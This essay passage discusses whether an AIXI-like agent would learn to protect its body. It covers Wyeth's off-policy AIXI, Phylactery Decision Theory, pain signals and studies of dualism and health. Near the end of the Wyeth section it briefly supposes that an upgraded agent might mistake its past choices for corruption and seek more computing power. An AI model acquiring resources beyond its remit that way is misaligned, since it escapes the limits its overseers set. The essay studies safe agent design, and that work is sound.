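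### Losing a part first

An agent could learn more safely if it had several bodies and lost them one at a time. Itaibn0 imagines a single AIXI running on machines that are in different places and share their data. When a machine breaks, the agent can no longer see or act in that place. Suppose there are ten machines and each earns a reward of 1 per step. After three accidents, the agent has seen its reward fall from 10 to 9, 8 and 7, a steady decline that Bensinger thought an ordinary life would lack. A short program that fits this history predicts a reward of 0 when no machines are left.

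A commenter called lmm objects that the agent would learn only that destroying certain buildings makes a city go dark. It might think of the machines as useful allies and never as itself. But it would have the same reason to protect them either way. As itaibn0 points out, if losing a machine didn't reduce its reward at all, even an agent that understood exactly what it was would have little reason to care.

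AIXI would find it harder to learn from watching another agent's destruction. The commenter cromulented points out that AIXI's own percepts continue after its twin is destroyed, so the event is just one more input. Another commenter, matheist, suggests putting several computable versions of AIXI in one room and letting each receive the others' percepts. If an anvil crushed one of them, the others would start to receive garbage from it. They might then infer that the same kind of machine produces their own percepts, so they should stay away from anvils. Bensinger's post argues that two such agents could never fully understand each other or draw direct conclusions about themselves from what happened to the other, because neither AIXI nor its computable version includes itself among its hypotheses. People constantly use this kind of evidence because each believes they are one mind among many.

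### Recomputing past choices

Wyeth and Hutter disagreed about the anvil for some time before finding that they had different ideas of what AIXI does after its body performs an act it would not have chosen. AIXI's definition determines what it does after any history it could produce itself. But action corruption, such as an engineer's electrode making the wrong hand move, creates histories that AIXI could not have produced.

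The usual extension of AIXI takes the recorded history as given and chooses the best action from there. Wyeth compares this to a player who takes over a video game after watching an incompetent friend play. The player learns nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's bad moves. Similarly, an AIXI that finds "moved the right hand" in its history treats that act like any other input. It never considers that it would have chosen the left hand, so it can't learn that the electrode interferes with its choices.

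Wyeth's off-policy version of AIXI ignores the recorded acts and works out what it would have chosen:

1. It computes AIXI's choice at the first step, a\*_1.
2. It takes the percept that actually arrived, e_1, and computes what AIXI would choose after a\*_1 and e_1. This is a\*_2.
3. It continues in this way up to the present, then makes AIXI's choice for the history a\*_1 e_1 a\*_2 e_2 and so on.

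The agent must break ties between equally good actions by a fixed rule, so that each sequence of percepts leads to exactly one sequence of actions. The extra work multiplies the running time by roughly the number of steps so far.

Suppose the agent chooses its left hand but the electrode moves its right. Under the usual extension, the history records "right hand chosen, right hand seen moving", which is what a healthy robot would expect. Under Wyeth's version, it records "left hand chosen, right hand seen moving", which needs an explanation.

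Wyeth proves that this version of AIXI treats interference as part of its environment. Let μ be the real environment, which responds to what the body does. Let f(a′ | a) be the probability that the body does a′ when the agent chooses a. This probability may also depend on what has happened so far, but the notation here leaves that out. Now define a second environment, μ_f, which takes the agent's choices, corrupts them according to f, and passes the results to μ:

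μ_f(e_1 … e_t || a_1 … a_t) = Σ μ(e_1 … e_t || a′_1 … a′_t) × f(a′_1 | a_1) × … × f(a′_t | a_t)

The sum runs over every series of acts the body might perform. The theorem is that the off-policy agent, when f corrupts its acts in μ, receives any series of percepts with the same probability as an ordinary, uncorrupted AIXI in μ_f. The proof is short:

1. In μ, the probability of a particular series of bodily acts and percepts is μ(e || a′) multiplied by the probability of each bodily act.
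2. To find the probability of a bodily act, one would normally average over everything the agent might have chosen. The off-policy agent is certain to choose a\*_i at step i, so the average reduces to f(a′_i | a\*_i).
3. Adding up over every series of bodily acts gives μ_f(e || a\*), by the definition of μ_f.
4. An ordinary AIXI in μ_f would make the same choices a\* after the same percepts, so this is also the probability that it receives them.

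Percepts include rewards, so the two agents also have the same expected reward. AIXI's mixture already includes environments like μ_f if a program can compute the corruption. AIXI can represent a world where its chosen actions are no longer carried out, though not damage to the way it chooses.

Wyeth concludes that the off-policy agent deals with computable corruption optimally. This means only that it does as well as AIXI would in μ_f. If AIXI would drop an anvil in μ_f before it had learned anything, the off-policy agent would do the same in μ. To avoid this, it still has to learn about anvils before it has the chance to drop one.

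### From a magnet to an anvil

Wyeth proposes that engineers interfere harmlessly with the agent's hardware before giving it any powerful tools. The interference follows the laws of physics, so a program that describes both the outside world and the physics of the hardware is a fairly simple explanation of what the agent sees. According to the same physics, a crushed machine would never carry out the agent's choices again.

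To see how this could work, suppose engineers hold a magnet near one of a robot's chips while it chooses which hand to move. The robot considers two environments:

- In the *body-independent* environment, the wrong hand moves 10% of the time, with or without the magnet. Life continues after an anvil falls, so dropping one is worth 11.
- In the *body-dependent* environment, the magnet raises the chance that the wrong hand moves to 80%. There is also a 90% chance that an anvil would leave the robot with no influence and no reward, which is worth 0. Otherwise, dropping it is worth 11.

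Describing the body-dependent environment takes 10 more bits, so its odds start at 1 to 1,024. Each time the wrong hand moves near the magnet, the odds rise by a factor of 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. If c is the robot's credence in the body-dependent environment, dropping the anvil is worth 11 × (1 − 0.9c) and refraining is worth 10.

| Trials in which the wrong hand moved | Odds of body-dependent environment | Credence | Value of dropping |
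|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% | 10.99 |
| 1 | 1 to 128 | 0.8% | 10.92 |
| 2 | 1 to 16 | 5.9% | 10.42 |
| 3 | 1 to 2 | 33.3% | 7.70 |
| 4 | 4 to 1 | 80.0% | 3.08 |

After three such trials, the robot refrains from dropping the anvil. Under the usual extension of AIXI, the same trials would have the opposite effect. The robot would record moving the wrong hand as its own act, see that hand move, and conclude that the magnet had done nothing. Each trial would multiply the odds by 0.2 / 0.9, and after four trials they would be about 1 to 420,000.

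The off-policy robot has learned only that a broken machine might not carry out its choices, which is enough for it to protect the machine. It has not become a physicalist, because in both environments its choices come from outside and nothing can damage them.

The step from magnets to anvils is the easiest to question, because the trials contain no anvils. The 90% reflects a preference for simple rules, such as "more damage means more interference". Someone could instead hold that the magnet disturbs the link between mind and body, and that destroying the link would free the mind. But the robot doesn't need to be confident that this is wrong. With 80% credence in the body-dependent environment, it would refrain even if it gave the simple rule a probability of only 12%.

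Wyeth's argument has several conditions, including that the agent must be able to perceive the interference, since the agent ignores the record of what its body did. He proves a stronger version of the theorem for an agent whose percepts always show its acts. He also suggests that people may resemble this agent. They perceive their own acts when they see their hands move and hear themselves speak, and psychologists can predict some decisions before the person is aware of them. People may therefore remember only what they saw themselves do and fill in the choices afterwards. Wyeth says this argument about people is far from rigorous.

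The agent also needs guidance early on, because in the example a robot that got hold of an anvil after two trials would still drop it. The engineers must also supply data about the outside world so that the agent can recognise the interference as ordinary physics.

Finally, the agent must be a very good approximation of AIXI. An approximation makes better choices when it has more computing power. After an upgrade, it might recompute its past, find that it would now have chosen differently, and mistake its old choices for corruption. It might then seek more computing power to prevent corruption. Wyeth has not been able to prove whether this would happen.

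The agent might also make the opposite mistake and conclude that it controls nothing, because its hardware produces its acts even when nobody interferes. Wyeth expects the evidence to prevent this. While the hardware works properly, the recomputed choice always matches what the body does, but predictions from physics are less reliable. If those predictions were right 95% of the time, the chance of getting 100 in a row right would be about 0.6%. The agent would therefore keep believing it was in control until the magnet took control away.

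### Learning where control lies

Wyeth's agent knows from the start which signals are its choices. *Phylactery Decision Theory*, which Bunthut proposed in 2021, is for an agent that has to learn this. It takes an existing decision theory, such as causal decision theory (CDT), and adds a way to learn what that theory's recommendations control.

In the simplest version, the agent knows its outputs and predicts them along with everything else. A mechanism then draws each output at random from the probabilities the agent predicted. The agent starts out believing that its outputs will follow the base theory's recommendations. The mechanism makes this belief true, and the agent then observes that it was right.

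In the full version, the agent has only a list of events it might control. It gives most of its credence to the hypothesis that all of them will follow the recommendations. Each hypothesis that leaves out one event gets a small weight ε, each that leaves out two gets ε², and so on.

Suppose the list contains a robot's arm, a lamp across the room and the weather, and ε is 0.01. The correct hypothesis, that the robot controls only its arm, starts with a weight of about 0.0001. The base theory recommends raising the arm, lighting the lamp and making it sunny. The arm goes up, the lamp stays dark and it rains. This rules out every hypothesis in which the robot controls the lamp or the weather. The only other hypothesis left is that the robot controls nothing, which started with a hundredth of the correct hypothesis's weight. If an uncontrolled arm would have gone up half the time, the robot is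 now about 99.5% sure that it controls its arm.

The agent learns what information it has in a similar way. It first assumes that its outputs will be whatever the base theory would recommend to someone who knew the whole truth, and it drops this assumption when the evidence contradicts it. Bunthut describes the general method as believing in the best possible world until the evidence rules it out, then believing in the next best.

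Bunthut calls the theory a hack and notes that the agent doesn't represent the effect of its beliefs on the world. One critic pointed out that the theory ranks hypotheses by how much control they give the agent, when less control might lead to a better result. Bunthut replied that the theory could rank them by how good the resulting world would be, but that the agent might then face endlessly many wonderful worlds it can't bring about.

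This optimism would be dangerous for an agent with an anvil. Suppose the list treats each of the next 1,000 movements of the robot's arm as a separate event. The hypothesis that the anvil would end the robot's control of the arm leaves out all 1,000, so its initial weight is about 0.01^1000, or 10^(−2000). Harmless tests, such as losing control of the arm near a magnet, would do little to raise that weight, because they are not linked to losing control later. The agent would need to favour simple rules about control, such as "my arm obeys me as long as my machine works". Bunthut accepts that the weights would have to depend on complexity as well as optimism.

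### Pain as a training signal

Designers could also put sensors in the agent's body and lower its reward whenever the sensors detect damage. Wyeth thinks some equivalent of pain would be wise. AIXI would receive these signals long before it knew what caused them, and it would learn to avoid the events that came before them. The designers would therefore not have to explain to AIXI what "its body" is.

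In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, Peterdjones argues that pain is imperfect but trains most people not to do suicidally stupid things. Bensinger replies that pain doesn't stop them from drinking too much or texting while driving. He also thinks an agent that relied on punishment would need a lot of supervision.

A pain sensor does avoid one of his objections to the tutor, because it is always with the body and the agent can't wait until it leaves. It can also give a warning before the damage is serious. Suppose a robot drops weights of 1, 2 and 4 kilograms on its casing and loses 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 units of reward. The simplest rule is that the robot loses 0.1 units per kilogram, so it should lose 10 if it drops a 100-kilogram anvil. Even if the robot is certain of dualism, dropping the anvil is then worth only 11 − 10 = 1, so the robot refrains.

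But a cleverer robot might realise that the anvil would destroy the sensors too. If it expected the pain to subtract only 0.5 before the sensors broke, dropping the anvil would be worth 10.50, and a robot certain of dualism would drop it. Pain also doesn't protect against dangers that don't hurt, such as radiation that corrupts a robot's memory.

### Does belief change how people treat their bodies?

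Hutter appeals to the example of people, but feeling pain, growing up under their parents' supervision and seeing other people die may have protected those who believed in souls. Many also belonged to religions that forbid suicide. V_V notes that believers wear helmets and go to hospital, and suspects that their stated belief in a better life after death has little influence on what they do. If so, believers are poor evidence about AIXI, which acts on all its beliefs.

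Hutter's premise that people tend to be dualists has good support. *Are You a Closet Dualist?* cites a large literature suggesting that people intuitively see the mind as separate from the body. Psychologists have also studied whether this view makes people take less care of themselves.

In *The mind is willing, but the flesh is weak*, Forstmann, Burgmer and Mussweiler (2012) reported four small experiments in which they used short texts, scrambled sentences or a writing task to prompt some people to think about dualism and others about physicalism. The last column of the table gives the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the prompts had no effect.

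| Participants | Measure | Dualism | Physicalism | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 people online | Own report of healthy habits, from 1 to 9 | 5.10 | 5.52 | 0.047 |
| 30 men online | Attitude to healthy habits, from −4 to 4 | 0.84 | 1.43 | 0.053 |
| 33 people choosing a cookbook | Share who chose a healthy one | 41% | 75% | 0.049 |
| 53 students having lunch | Rating of how healthy the meal was, from 1 to 9 | 4.43 | 5.52 | 0.046 |

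All four differences are in the direction dualism would suggest, but the evidence is weak. The samples are small, and every p-value in the table is close to 0.05, the usual limit for calling a result significant. If the effect were real, the p-values would probably vary more, with some clearer results and some failures. Researchers have also struggled to repeat other well-known experiments in which a brief prompt seemed to change people's behaviour.

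In a fifth experiment, Forstmann and colleagues showed 29 people pictures of either healthy things, such as fruit, or unhealthy things, such as ice cream, then asked how separate mind and body are on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.08 after the unhealthy pictures and 3.06 after the healthy ones. Dualism and unhealthy behaviour might therefore encourage each other.

Two of the same researchers, Burgmer and Forstmann, later used larger samples. Their 2018 paper, *Mind-body dualism and health revisited*, found that dualism went with less healthy habits among 304 adults, though it accounted for only about 4% of the variation in habits. They also questioned 313 people on the streets of a German city. Customers of a fast-food restaurant scored 4.06 for dualism, compared with 2.86 for customers of a salad bar. The differences between shoppers at conventional and organic groceries, and between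 people using an escalator and the stairs, were smaller and not statistically significant. Burgmer and Forstmann acknowledge that somebody who has just eaten a cheeseburger may find it comforting to think that it can harm only the body.

The researchers also tested the possible explanation that dualists think their mental well-being depends less on their physical condition. They asked 201 people to argue for or against physicalism. Those who argued for it agreed more strongly that bodily states affect mental well-being (5.18 versus 4.76 on a seven-point scale). In another experiment, just before New Year, they encouraged 296 people to accept or reject that connection. Those who had argued for it were slightly more committed to healthy resolutions, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.067).

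An independent replication attempt had mixed results. Philipp (2017), in *Dualistic beliefs effects on health behaviours*, found that among 100 randomly selected New Zealanders, those with stronger dualistic beliefs tended to rate their own health as poorer. He also ran a preregistered experiment with young adults. The dualist prompt may have reduced their sense of control over their health, but its effect on their behaviour was less clear than in the original experiments.

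*Non-suicidal self-injury is linked to mind-body intuitions* (Berent, Boccagno and Hooley, 2026) compared 47 people who had deliberately injured themselves with 52 who never had. Participants judged which mental traits would survive in an exact copy of a person's body and which would survive in an afterlife. People with more severe self-injury tended to give more physicalist answers. The study was small and exploratory, and its design can't show whether the intuitions contributed to the injuries, but its results don't support the idea that people harm their bodies because they think of them as separate from their minds.

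Overall, dualism may make people slightly more careless about food and exercise. Nothing in these studies suggests that it makes them careless about anvils.

### People who cannot feel pain

One way to separate pain from belief is to study people with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited condition. *Congenital insensitivity to pain and anhidrosis*, a report on a nine-year-old girl and her younger brother, notes that patients inflict many of their own wounds out of curiosity. AIXI's critics expect it to drop the anvil out of curiosity too.

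Some of these patients also have intellectual disabilities, as *Case Study of a Rare Genetic Disorder* points out, so lack of pain does not always fully explain their injuries. But children who were developing normally have also injured themselves in similar ways. Akhaddar and Malih (2014), in *Neglected painless wounds in a child with congenital insensitivity to pain*, describe a 13-year-old boy with normal mental development who had injured himself since early childhood and had lost a toe and part of a finger. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* describes a boy whose development was normal at 18 months. He bit himself, hit his head and fractured his skull several times without feeling pain.

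It is unlikely that these children hurt themselves because they were more dualist than other children. Forstmann and colleagues cite evidence that young children in general tend towards dualism. In one study, kindergartners who heard a story about a mouse eaten by an alligator were more likely to say that the dead mouse still had emotions and beliefs than that its body still worked. Other preschoolers knew that people need a brain to remember things, but thought of it as a tool, like a calculator. Most children with such beliefs can feel pain and do not injure themselves in this way.

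This suggests that pain does more than belief to protect young children. Case reports can't show how much more, because doctors tend to write about the most severe cases and few reports record what the children believed about their minds.

Supervision can partly make up for the absence of pain. According to *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis*, nearly 20% of children with one form of the condition used to die before age three. Survival has improved with earlier diagnosis, careful monitoring and better care. Injuries didn't cause all the deaths, since these children also can't sweat properly and may overheat. *Congenital insensitivity to pain associated with PRDM12 mutation* describes how difficult it is for parents to look after a child who keeps getting hurt without noticing.

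People are good evidence that an agent can believe its mind is separate from its body and still protect that body, as long as it feels pain and has someone to watch over it while it learns. They are much weaker evidence about an agent that has neither. Even people can't rely on pain to avoid a danger that doesn't hurt. A person stays out of a radioactive room because they know radiation has killed others and believe their own body works the same way. AIXI can't draw that kind of conclusion from seeing a ruined twin, but Wyeth's version might also stay out if engineers had first shown it how a little interference changes its choices.
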